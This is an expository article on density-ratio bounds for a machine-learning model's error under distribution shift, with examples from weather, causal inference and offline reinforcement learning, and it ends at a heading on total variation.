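# Density-ratio bounds on out-of-distribution error, and structured models that can do without them

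## Training distribution, deployment distribution and covariate shift

Out-of-distribution error is the error a machine-learning model makes on inputs that come from a different distribution than its training data. In supervised learning, an algorithm receives labeled examples and picks a function that predicts the labels of new inputs. People often then use that function in a different setting; for example, developers might train a diagnostic model on records from European hospitals and install it in Asian ones. The classical theory of learning, which dates from the 1980s, does not cover this step. Its guarantees depend on the training and test data having the same distribution, as Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) point out in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

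The usual way to bound error in deployment is to multiply the error on training inputs by the largest density ratio, which is the largest factor by which any input is more likely in deployment than in training. This ratio is often enormous or infinite. Even then, some models of restricted form stay accurate in deployment, including additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature.

### Lightning on two coasts

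Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, describe a model that predicts the probability of a lightning storm from weather measurements such as temperature and precipitation. Its developers fit it to records from west-coast US cities and then use it on the east coast. Rain on the west coast falls mainly in the cold months. The east coast also gets rain in the warm months, and summer is often the wettest season in the south-east, so warm, wet days are common in Florida but unusual in California.

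Training inputs come from the source distribution, P, which here is the weather of the western cities. Inputs in deployment come from the target distribution, Q, which here is the weather of the eastern cities. An input x is one day's temperature and rainfall, and each of those two numbers is a feature. The marginal distribution of a feature is its distribution ignoring the other features, while the joint distribution covers the combinations. Dong and Ma chose the example because the joint distributions may overlap much less than the marginals. The marginals overlap well because temperatures on the two coasts cover a similar range, but temperature and rain go together differently in the two places.

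The precise definition of overlap uses the support of a distribution, which is the region of inputs to which the distribution gives probability. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses a formal definition in which an input belongs to the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability. If warm wet days never happened on the west coast, they would lie outside the support of P, even though warm days and wet days were both common there.

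The label y is 1 if a storm occurs and 0 if none does. The function f*(x) is the expected label at input x, which here is the true probability of a storm on a day with that temperature and rainfall. Covariate shift ("covariate" is the statistician's word for a feature) means that P and Q differ but f* is the same under both, so the mix of days changes but days with the same temperature and rainfall still have the same chance of a storm. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, require slightly more. They assume that the whole distribution of labels at each input stays fixed, not only its mean. For labels that are 0 or 1, the two conditions are equivalent.

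### What counts as error

Let f be the learned function and f* the true one. The error function is h = f − f*. If the model gives a 70% chance of lightning on days when the true chance is 20%, then h = 0.5 on those days. The source error is E_P[h²], the average of h² over inputs from P, and the target error is E_Q[h²], the same average over inputs from Q. Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) set up the regression problem the same way in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios* and ask how the two errors relate.

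Nobody observes h directly, since nobody observes f*. Developers can observe only the gap between prediction and label, y − f(x), which equals (y − f*(x)) − h(x). Square this and average it under Q. The cross term vanishes, because y − f*(x) averages to zero at every x, and what remains is

E_Q[(y − f(x))²] = E_Q[h²] + E_Q[(y − f*(x))²].

The last term is noise that no model can remove. Where the true chance of a storm is 30%, even a perfect forecast has an average squared gap of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The same identity holds under P, but the noise term may differ in size. A model with h = 0 everywhere would have a larger raw error in the east if the east had more days when the chance of lightning was close to 50%. Using h instead of the raw error removes this effect.

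Since E_P[h²] is an average, it can hide a large error on a rare kind of day. Some invented figures make the point. Sort days into four kinds, and suppose that on both coasts half of all days are warm and half are wet, so that the marginals agree exactly. Two models, A and B, make different mistakes:

| Kind of day | Share under P (west) | Share under Q (east) | h for model A | h for model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
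| Cold, wet | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Cold, dry | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm, wet | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Warm, dry | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Source error** | | | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Target error** | | | 0.0625 | 0.02 |

Both models have a source error of 0.02. Model A is badly wrong on warm wet days and right on all others. Its target error is about three times as large, because warm wet days are about three times as common in the east. Model B is mildly wrong on all warm days, wet or dry, and its target error is also 0.02 because both coasts have equally many warm days. So nobody can tell from the source error alone which model they have. If the west had no warm wet days, model A would have a source error of zero and would still be off by 0.5 on every warm wet day in Florida.

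### When does a small error stay small?

Whether model A is possible depends on the model class F, the set of functions from which the learner may choose. F might contain all linear functions of the features, or every function that a neural network of a certain size can compute. Suppose F contains only functions of temperature, and the true chance of lightning also depends on temperature alone. Then h, the difference of two such functions, depends only on temperature too. It must take the same value on warm wet days as on warm dry ones, which rules out model A. If the temperature marginals are equal, source error and target error are then equal for every model in F, however temperature and rain combine in the east.

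That argument relied on a property of the true function f* as well as of the model. A problem is well-specified when f* belongs to the model class F, and misspecified when it does not. In the well-specified case, h is always a difference between two members of F, so any restriction on F also restricts the possible errors. If lightning also depends on rain, a temperature-only model has an h that varies with rainfall, and the equality no longer holds.

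Making F larger makes well-specification more plausible, but it also adds pairs of functions that agree in the west and disagree in the east. Ge and colleagues argue that the assumption has become more realistic because modern models have enough parameters to come close to representing almost any true rule. But Dong and Ma prove that, under a mild technical condition, even two-layer neural networks can agree perfectly on P and behave very differently on Q once part of Q lies outside the support of P. F therefore has to be large enough to contain the true rule but small enough to exclude model A.

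Dong and Ma ask the general question of which P, Q and F guarantee that any two functions in F that agree on P also agree on Q. If one function is the learned model and the other is f*, the question becomes when a small average of h² under P guarantees a small average under Q.

A guarantee has to hold for the worst h the class permits, because nobody knows which h they have. Model B would transfer well, but that doesn't improve the guarantee for a class that also contains A. The guarantee also depends on the two distributions. If the western records had a few more warm wet days, A's mistake would add more to the source error. If the model were used in another western city with the same winter rains, A's mistake would hardly matter. It therefore makes little sense to call a model robust to distribution shift without naming the shift, or to call a shift large without naming the class of functions.

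### Labels that follow a different rule

The lightning example shows how the covariate shift assumption can fail. *Performance of a simple proxy for U.S. cloud-to-ground lightning* (Lepore, Koshak and colleagues, 2018) compared lightning counts for 2003–2016 with the precipitation rate multiplied by a measure of the energy available to rising air. This predictor was scaled so that its national total matched the number of flashes. The ratio of actual to predicted flashes was close to one east of the Rocky Mountains but far below one in a narrow band along the West Coast. The same rain and storm energy go with much less lightning on the coast, so a rule fitted there would predict too little for the east.

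Their predictor is not quite the same as Dong and Ma's, but temperature and rainfall alone probably leave out at least as much information. The NOAA National Severe Storms Laboratory, a US government research centre, attributes the scarcity of west-coast thunderstorms partly to cool Pacific water, which makes the air that moves inland more stable. Temperature and rainfall don't include this cause, so the expected label for the same input differs between the coasts. The assumption that the same rule holds on both coasts is an idealisation that is useful for studying changes in the inputs but doubtful as meteorology.

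A change in the rule itself is usually called concept shift. It can come from a change in what people mean by a label, or from a missing variable, as with the ocean. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the inputs prevail in computer vision, where people label different images consistently, while changes in the rule prevail in tables of data, where relevant variables are often missing. Adding the missing variable is an obvious remedy, but it can increase the shift in the inputs. Including offshore water temperature makes a common rule for both coasts more plausible, but the temperatures themselves may be very different in the east.

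With labels from both places, analysts can try to separate a change in the mix of inputs from a change in the rule linking inputs to labels. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) considers using a model in Maryland that was trained on West Virginia data to predict employment. To isolate the change in the rule, the method takes the model's expected loss at each input under each state's rule, averages both over the same distribution of inputs, and compares the averages, so any difference cannot come from a different mix of people.

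Such a comparison needs inputs that occur in both places. Chen and Xia observe that where the source has no data, "the same rule" is not a determinate claim. Probability theory fixes the expected label under P only up to sets of inputs that have zero probability under P, so the western distribution is compatible with any rule on warm wet days, which never occur in the west. Most results about unseen inputs assume that a single f* governs all days and belongs to a particular model class, but this assumption then supplies information that no amount of western data could. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, says the most common mistake in this area is naming a type of shift without checking whether the part that is supposed to stay stable is believable.

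### Too few samples

Developers have only n labelled days from P, and a flexible model can fit those days closely while E_P[h²] remains large. This is sampling error, the subject of the classical theory, and it arises even when Q and P are identical. Zhao separates it from shift by writing the expected loss under Q as the expected loss under P plus a term for the effect of changing distributions. Sampling error concerns how well the loss under P can be estimated from the training sample. The second term would remain even if that loss were known exactly.

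The practical difference is whether more data helps. Ge and colleagues study well-specified models with a fixed number of parameters, fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Under regularity conditions, and once n is large enough, their bound on the excess loss under Q falls in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as many source examples cut the bound to about a tenth. (The constant still depends on P and Q, so a shift can increase sampling error.) But if the west coast has no warm wet days and the class contains every function, a million more western days would do nothing to constrain the predictions for warm wet days.

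Most results on transfer therefore leave out the sampling problem. They assume E_P[h²] is known, either from theory or from a large held-out set of source data with the noise accounted for, and bound the factor by which it can grow when the inputs come from Q.

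## How the density ratio bounds the error on new data

Write w(x) = dQ/dP(x) for the density ratio at input x, which is just Q(x)/P(x) if there are finitely many kinds of input. In the table of warm, cold, wet and dry days, w is 0.25/0.08 = 3.125 on warm wet days and on cold dry days, and about 0.6 on the other two kinds. The ratio bound C is the largest value of w, here 3.125, and the standard guarantee is

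E_Q[h²] ≤ C · E_P[h²].

With a source error of 0.02, the target error can be at most 0.0625. Model A, which was wrong only on warm wet days, had exactly that target error. Model B's target error stayed at 0.02.

### The derivation

Write the target error as a sum over inputs, then multiply and divide each term by P(x):

E_Q[h²] = Σ Q(x) h(x)² = Σ P(x) · (Q(x)/P(x)) · h(x)² = E_P[w h²].

Statisticians call this step a change of measure. It turns an average over Q into a weighted average over P with the same value. For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums. The step requires that Q has no mass where P has none. If some kind of day occurs in the east but never in the west, the ratio has a zero denominator, and an average over western days leaves out that kind of day.

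Next, replace w(x) by C at every input. Since h² is never negative, this can only make the average larger:

E_P[w h²] ≤ C · E_P[h²].

Here w must be bounded, meaning that a finite C exists. Being finite at each input isn't enough, because w could still grow without limit across inputs. Strictly, C is the essential supremum of w, the smallest number that w exceeds only on a set of inputs with zero probability under P. C is at least 1, because w averages to 1 under P, and it equals 1 only when P and Q are the same.

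The derivation also assumes covariate shift, meaning that h is the same function on both coasts. Suppose the two coasts had identical weather, so that C = 1, and a model had zero error in the west. If the true chance of lightning were 0.3 higher in the east on every kind of day, the model's target error would be 0.09, but the bound would be zero.

Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, call the inequality the standard distribution shift bound and define C as the smallest number for which Q(A) ≤ C · P(A) for every set of inputs A. The days on which a model makes some mistake can therefore be at most C times as common in deployment as in training. This condition includes the requirement about missing mass, since P(A) = 0 forces Q(A) = 0. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, note that it places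 the support of Q inside the support of P. Aaronson and colleagues use a variant that ignores sets whose target probability is below a chosen threshold.

The same argument works for any loss that is never negative, including the raw squared difference between prediction and label. If the whole distribution of labels at each input stays fixed, the density ratio for labelled examples equals the ratio for inputs alone, as *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) explains. But bounding the raw loss also multiplies the noise by C. With noise of 0.21 on every day and a source error of 0.02, the raw loss in the west is 0.23, and multiplying by 3.125 gives a limit of 0.72 for the east. Bounding h² and then adding the noise gives a limit of 0.27.

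### No smaller constant works

Take a world with only two possible inputs. The source distribution gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the target distribution gives them 0.5 each. Then w is 5/9 at the first input and 5 at the second, so C = 5. How much the error grows depends on where it lies:

| h at first input | h at second input | Source error | Target error | Target ÷ source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
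| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

The growth factor in the last column is always a weighted average of the two values of w, where each input's weight is its share of the source error. In the third row, each input contributes 0.1 to the source error, so the growth factor is halfway between 5/9 and 5. When all the error is on the second input, the growth factor is 5, which equals the bound.

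The general proof replaces the single point with a set of inputs. Suppose C is finite, and let A be the set of inputs where w is greater than C − ε, for any ε > 0. By the definition of C, this set has positive probability under P. Let h equal 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. The source error is P(A), and the target error is the average of w · h² under P, which is at least (C − ε) · P(A). The error therefore grows by a factor of at least C − ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no constant below C can hold for every h. If w is unbounded, the same construction on the set where w exceeds any number M gives growth of at least M, so no finite constant works.

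Restricting predictions to valid probabilities doesn't reduce the growth factor. For example, the prediction on A can be the true probability plus 0.5 where the true probability is at most 0.5, and the true probability minus 0.5 where it is higher. The prediction then stays between 0 and 1, and h² is 0.25 throughout A.

C is the best constant, but the bound can still be loose at a particular level of source error. In the two-input world, suppose h lies between −1 and 1 and the source error is 0.2. The bound allows a target error of 1, but the largest possible target error is 0.56 (third row of the table). The second input can account for only 0.1 of the source error, so the rest has to fall on the first input, where w is small.

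### What the bound does not require

The inequality holds however f was obtained, whether it is a linear regression, a neural network that has memorised its training set or a rule that a forecaster wrote by hand. If developers compare a thousand models and keep the best one, the inequality still holds for that model, provided they use its true source error and not its error on the training sample. The true function doesn't have to belong to the model class. C depends only on P and Q, so it needs to be calculated only once for all models.

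The bound needs no assumption about the shape of f* that could turn out to be false, but it requires a source error C times smaller than the target error. With C = 5, a developer who wants to guarantee a target error of 0.01 needs a source error of 0.002. If the error falls in proportion to 1/n, that takes five times as many examples as a source error of 0.01. This may be quite practical for a moderate C.

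### Reweighting the training examples

The equality E_Q[h²] = E_P[w h²] also gives a training method called importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by w(x) so that the average over source examples estimates the average loss under Q. Shimodaira (2000) showed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* that, in large samples, the density ratio is the optimal weight if the model is misspecified, but equal weights are optimal if it is well-specified. At moderate sample sizes, the best choice is somewhere between the two.

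Suppose the true function in the two-input world is 0 at the first input and 1 at the second, and the model can only predict a constant c. Ordinary training minimises 0.9c² + 0.1(1 − c)², which gives c = 0.1 and a target error of 0.41. Weighted training multiplies the terms by 5/9 and 5, so it minimises 0.5c² + 0.5(1 − c)². That gives c = 0.5 and a target error of 0.25, the best any constant can do. The weighted model has a larger source error, 0.25 against 0.09, because weighting raises the error on inputs that are common in the source to lower it on inputs that are more common under Q.

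If the model could instead choose a separate value for each input, ordinary training would eventually get both right and the weights would not be needed. This holds more generally because the ratio bound is C times the source error. When a well-specified model's source error goes to zero and C is finite, the bound also goes to zero. A misspecified model's source error never falls below some positive minimum, so the bound never falls below C times that minimum, which can be large when C is large.

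Weighting can also correct the estimate of how well a model will do. Developers often choose between models by cross-validation, training on part of the data and measuring the loss on the rest. Under covariate shift, this estimates the average loss on the training distribution instead of the target distribution. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each held-out loss by w. They prove that if one example is held out at a time, the average weighted loss equals, in expectation, the target loss of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof holds for any loss, model or training method, but assumes w is finite and known.

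In one of their simulations, the researchers fitted a straight line to a curved function. Training inputs were centred on 1, and test inputs were centred on 2 with half the spread, so C is about 29. They used weights of w^λ, with λ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting), and chose λ by cross-validation. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.077 with weighted cross-validation and 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation. Choosing λ using the test error itself gave 0.069.

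They included the intermediate values of λ because full weighting can be unstable. Suppose a developer in the two-input world wants to estimate the target error of the model in the table's last row, which is wrong only at the second input. Each source example contributes 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.5, which equals the target error, but the variance is 2.25. Examples drawn from Q would have a variance of 0.25, so the weighted estimate needs nine times as many examples for the same precision.

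The average square of a weighted loss is at most C times the average square of the unweighted loss under Q. A finite C therefore limits the variance, though a finite average of w² is enough for some results. If w is unbounded, a few examples with very large weights can dominate the estimate. Where Q has mass and P has none, there are no examples to reweight, so the method ignores that part of the target distribution.

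In practice w is also unknown, so analysts have to estimate it from unlabelled inputs from both distributions. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024) point out in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* that estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other magnifies the errors in both. Better methods estimate the ratio directly, but errors in that estimate still carry over into the fitted model. Kato et al. add a separate estimate of the true function, and their method converges to the right answer if either that estimate or the estimated ratio does. They too assume that the ratio is bounded.

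Learning theorists have been more pessimistic about what unlabelled data can do. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) constructs pairs of tasks that look identical in the available training data, where reweighting greatly improves learning on one and badly harms it on the other. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that the number of samples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions relating source and target. Most of those samples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually easy to collect.

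Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner (2012), in *Domain adaptation*, prove that a learner that must choose its model from a predefined class needs data from the target distribution. In the constant model above, for example, the best c is the target probability of the second input, which no number of source examples can determine.

### The same ratio in reinforcement learning and causal inference

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm uses a fixed log of past decisions to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Each policy produces its own distribution of situations and actions. P is the distribution in the log, and Q is the distribution another policy would produce. Researchers call the largest ratio between them a concentrability coefficient.

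Unlike in ordinary prediction, Q here depends on the policy the algorithm ends up choosing. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad et al., 2021) reports that most earlier work therefore required a bounded ratio for every possible policy. That is a severe requirement, because the log has to cover even the actions of terrible policies. The single-policy version requires only that the log cover what the optimal policy would do. If the bound for that policy is 1, the log already matches optimal behaviour. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the close connection to imitation learning, where copying the logged decisions may be enough.

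*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that, for problems with finitely many situations and a fixed number of steps, the number of samples that suffices for a near-optimal policy is proportional to the single-policy coefficient. If the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the log.

Causal inference has the same quantity under the name of overlap. Suppose researchers want to know how treated patients would have fared without treatment. They learn from untreated patients and apply the result to treated ones, so P is the distribution of patient characteristics among the untreated and Q is the distribution among the treated. The propensity score e(x) is the probability that a patient with characteristics x receives treatment. If a share π of all patients receive it, Bayes' theorem gives

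w(x) = [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] · [(1 − π) / π].

Overlap requires e(x) to be strictly between 0 and 1. Strict overlap requires it to stay between η and 1 − η for some fixed η > 0. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that strict overlap is equivalent to upper and lower limits on the density ratio. With half the patients treated and η = 0.1, w can be at most 0.9/0.1 = 9. Only the upper limit matters for the effect on treated patients. Patients who almost never receive treatment are therefore not a problem, but those who almost always receive it are, because there are hardly any untreated patients like them. Inverse-probability weighting, the usual correction, is importance weighting with this ratio (*Stable Causal Estimation with Optimal Transport*, 2026).

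D'Amour and colleagues add that strict overlap is necessary for the standard guarantees because those guarantees assume almost nothing about how outcomes depend on patient characteristics. Researchers who make assumptions about that dependence can estimate the effect efficiently with weaker overlap.

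## Why the ratio is often infinite or too large to use

If C is infinite, the bound E_Q[h²] ≤ C · E_P[h²] places no limit on the target error for any positive source error, however small. A finite C can also be too large to use. When predictions and true probabilities lie between 0 and 1, h² is at most 1, so a limit of 1 or more excludes no possible error. At a source error of 0.02, this happens once C reaches 50. With a finite C, developers could in principle make the bound useful by getting the source error below 1/C.

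### Inputs that never occur in training

Kalavasis and colleagues list several common situations in which Q gives probability to inputs outside the support of P. One is truncation, where the training data leave out part of the population. Suppose researchers fit a model to a survey of households below an income limit, then apply it to all households. If 1% of households are above the limit, w is 0.99 for those below it and infinite for the rest, so C is infinite. But if h² is at most 1, the missing households can add no more than 0.01 to the target error.

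Another of their examples is a shift from the uniform distribution on [0, 1] to the uniform distribution on [1, 2]. Practically every target input is new, so a model with no source error could be wrong on all of them. C is infinite in this case too, but it is also infinite for a shift from [0, 1] to [0.01, 1.01], where only 1% of the target inputs are new. A developer therefore can't tell from an infinite C whether 1% or 100% of the target inputs are unfamiliar.

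New inputs can also be new combinations of familiar values, like the warm wet days in the lightning example. Kalavasis and colleagues mention matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a table, such as viewers' ratings of films. Every viewer and every film may appear in the data while many viewer–film pairs never do. Two features with ten values each form a hundred possible pairs, and C is infinite if even one pair that can occur in deployment never occurs in training.

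Aaronson and colleagues give an example in which a trivial change makes C infinite. A neural network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and the top-left pixel of every training image happens to be red. In use, that pixel is yellow and nothing else is different. Images with a yellow top-left pixel therefore have probability 0 under P and 1 under Q.

The worst case is a network that names the right animal when the pixel is red and the wrong one when it is yellow. Its source error is zero, but it misclassifies every image in use. This rule fits the training data as well as the intended rule does, and a neural network can represent it almost as easily. The ratio bound has to hold for every function, including this one, although nobody seriously expects a trained network to behave this way. Even if one training image in a million had a yellow pixel, C would still be at least a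 million.

Aaronson and colleagues trace the problem to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Define "grue" as green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has seen so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green". The date plays the same part as the pixel. If a model's inputs include a timestamp, all training inputs come before all deployment inputs, and C is infinite even if nothing else ever changes. (Their way out is to consider only functions that depend on a few features.)

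One feature is enough because adding features can never lower C. The density ratio for part of an input is the average of w, under P, over all inputs that share that part, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. So C for the whole image is at least as large as C for the pixel. Adding a missing variable, such as offshore water temperature in the lightning example, can therefore increase the shift. D'Amour and colleagues observe the same trade-off in causal inference, where recording more patient characteristics makes it easier to predict who received treatment.

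### Ratios with no upper limit

C can be infinite even if P covers every possible input. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of density ratios between processes that unfold over time, call this thin overlap and distinguish it from missing coverage. The normal distribution provides the simplest example. Let P be N(0, 1), with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Q be N(μ, 1). Dividing one density by the other gives

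w(x) = exp(−(x − μ)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(μx − μ²/2).

w grows without limit as x increases if μ is positive, or as x decreases if μ is negative, so C is infinite for every μ other than 0. With μ = 0.1, w doesn't reach 100 until x is about 46, which is 46 standard deviations from the mean. No one will ever see such an input, but it still counts towards the maximum.

The size of the shift does affect the second moment of w, the average of w² under P. It equals exp(μ²), which is 1.01 for μ = 0.1, 2.7 for μ = 1 and about 8,100 for μ = 3. Kalavasis and colleagues cite two normal distributions with different means as a case where the ratio is finite but grows exponentially with the squared distance between the means. That is correct for the second moment, but the maximum of w is infinite whenever the means differ.

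C is finite if Q is narrower than P. For Q = N(μ, σ²) with σ below 1, setting the derivative of log w to zero gives

C = (1/σ) · exp(μ² / (2(1 − σ²))).

With μ = 1, C is about 15 at σ = 0.9, about 80 billion at σ = 0.99, and infinite at σ = 1. An analyst would need roughly 20,000 observations to tell a standard deviation of 0.99 from 1. Strict overlap also requires a positive lower limit on w, and D'Amour and colleagues point out that two normal distributions can meet both limits only if they are identical.

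The ratio can be unbounded even when the inputs stay within a fixed range. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which P is uniform on [0, 1] and Q has density −log x. Then w = −log x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0. It exceeds 10 only for x below about 0.00005, where Q has about 0.05% of its probability. Liu and colleagues propose an estimator for such cases. They report that much of the existing theory assumes a ratio that is either bounded or exactly known, and that both assumptions often fail in practice.

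### Many small shifts

When features are independent under both distributions, the density ratio for the whole input is the product of the ratios for the individual features, so small differences compound quickly. Suppose each feature's distribution changes from N(0, 1) to N(0, 0.81), so its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.9. The ratio for one feature is largest at x = 0, where it is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. For d features, the largest ratio is C = (1/0.9)^d.

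| Number of features | C | Limit on target error if source error is 0.02 | Source error must be below this for a useful limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.022 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.87 | 0.057 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 194 | 3.9 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 37,600 | 750 | 0.00003 |
| 200 | 1.4 billion | 28 million | 0.0000000007 |

With a source error of 0.02, the bound is vacuous for 38 or more features, even though each feature has become slightly less variable and stayed within its old range.

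Inputs that practically never occur account for most of this growth. With 100 features, w reaches its maximum only where all of them are 0. The probability under Q that w is at least half its maximum is below 10⁻³⁶. If h² is at most 1, the largest target error compatible with a source error of 0.02 is about 0.25, while the bound allows 750. An increase from 0.02 to 0.25 would still matter to a user, but it is far smaller than the factor of 37,600 that the bound allows.

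Sequences have the same difficulty, because the ratio for a sequence is the product of the ratios for its steps. Chen and colleagues show that if the one-step ratios are independent and identically distributed, the second moment of the ratio for T steps is the one-step second moment raised to the power T. A one-step value of 1.1 becomes about 13,800 after 100 steps. A single step that never occurs in the source data makes the ratio infinite for every sequence that contains it. One of Chen and colleagues' examples is using logged responses from an earlier version of a language model to evaluate a new one.

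D'Amour and colleagues approach the question from the other side and ask what the two distributions must look like if the ratio is bounded. Their main result limits how far apart the feature means can be. Take any weighted sum of the features, g(x). Since w averages 1 under P,

E_Q[g] − E_P[g] = E_P[(w − 1)(g − E_P[g])].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the standard deviation of g under P times the square root of E_P[(w − 1)²]. That last average equals E_P[w²] − 1, which is at most C − 1. Choosing g to point along the difference between the two sets of means gives

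average gap in feature means ≤ √(V(C − 1)/d),

where V is the largest variance, under P, of any weighted sum whose squared weights add up to 1.

V is 1 for any number of independent features with variance 1, so the permitted gap shrinks as d grows. D'Amour and colleagues also assume a lower limit on w, which makes their bound slightly tighter. With half the patients treated and propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9, the bound limits the average gap to 2.67/√d standard deviations, which is 0.27 for 100 features and 0.027 for 10,000. A study that measures thousands of unrelated characteristics can therefore have strict overlap only if the treated and untreated patients have almost the same averages for almost all of them. Adding patients would not help, because the bound applies to the distributions, not the samples. The permitted gap need not shrink if the features are highly correlated, because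 V can then grow in proportion to d.

Strict overlap also limits how accurately any classifier can tell the groups apart. If propensity scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, accuracy is at most 90%. But many weak differences between the groups can together push accuracy well above that. The usual remedy is trimming, or dropping patients with extreme propensity scores, but it may leave very few patients. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of patients with scores between η and 1 − η is at most the error rate of the best classifier divided by η. If that classifier is 99% accurate and η is 0.1, researchers can keep at most 10% of the patients.

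High dimension doesn't always have these effects. If treatment depends on only a few characteristics, w depends only on those, and recording thousands of others leaves C unchanged. The same authors show that an unrecorded variable with few values, such as a patient type, can take the place of these characteristics. But these are assumptions about how patients came to be treated, and researchers would need a reason to believe them.

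### What real data can show about C

There seem to be no trustworthy measurements of C on real datasets, only lower bounds. Some of the best are in *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies* (Lei, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), which compares 185 participants in a US employment programme with several other groups on eight characteristics, such as age, education and earlier earnings. With 15,992 people from the Current Population Survey as the source and the participants as the target, the published figures imply that C is at least about 51, at 95% confidence. With 2,490 people from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics as the source, the lower bound is about 22. With the control group from the programme's own randomised experiment, the same method found no evidence that C was above 1. So eight ordinary features can be enough to make the error bound vacuous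 at a source error of 0.02, if outcomes are on a scale from 0 to 1.

For images, indirect evidence comes from networks trained to identify which dataset a picture came from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), such a network was right 69.2% of the time with six datasets, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. If the datasets contribute equally, the network gives an image the label of its own dataset with an average probability of 0.692, and each other label with an average probability of 0.308/5, or about 0.062. The density ratio must therefore reach 0.692/0.062, or about 11, for at least one pair of datasets, and the true maximum could be far higher. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) questions the common assumption that high accuracy on this task reflects meaningful differences in what the images show. C doesn't depend on whether the differences are meaningful, because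 a trivial but consistent mark raises the ratio just as the yellow pixel does.

Without further assumptions, no dataset can show that C is small. Suppose a developer has a million inputs from each distribution, and w looks close to 1 throughout. A kind of input that has probability one in a billion under Q and zero under P would probably appear in neither sample, yet it would make C infinite. Lei and colleagues use this kind of argument to conclude that data can reveal poor overlap but cannot establish good overlap. Knowing w exactly at every sampled input would still not be enough. *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (2026) proves that estimating an essential supremum to a given accuracy can take arbitrarily many samples.

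A finite sample also limits how large a ratio an analyst can demonstrate. If some kind of input never appears among N source examples, its probability under P could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. If a pixel was red in all of a million training images and is always yellow in use, the analyst can therefore conclude that C is at least about 330,000, but not that it is infinite. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) similarly shows that no method valid for all distributions can guarantee, from N samples, that the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average of log w under Q) is much larger than ln N. To know that C is infinite, an analyst has to know how the data arose, for example that the survey excluded households above an income limit.

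Fitting a model of the ratio and taking its largest value is unreliable too. Lei and colleagues simulated a study of 1,000 people with 50 characteristics in which everyone had a 50% chance of treatment, so w was 1 everywhere. They fitted a logistic regression, a correct model for these data, and its most extreme predictions made the overlap look far worse than it was. In a second simulation, with 500 people and 1,000 characteristics, the same approach made the overlap look far better than it was. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, trained a small neural network on 1,000 draws from each of two one-dimensional normal distributions. The network's estimate could fall far below the true ratio where the density in the denominator was close to zero, which is where the largest ratios are.

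*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz, 2023) evaluated existing guarantees on image-classification tasks with a shift between training and test data, and found all of them vacuous. Much of the looseness came from the terms for limited sample size, especially where they interacted with measures of the shift. After improvements to those terms, the tightest guarantee that could be estimated used importance weighting, but it requires developers to assume that the training and test distributions overlap.

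## Averaged ratios, and models whose outputs have no upper limit

C is the largest value of w, even if inputs with that value practically never occur. Other measures of shift average over the inputs or ignore the rarest ones, so they are often finite when C is infinite. Most of the resulting bounds also assume a limit B on the model's error at every input (|h| ≤ B). When predictions and true values are both probabilities, B is 1.

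### Total variation

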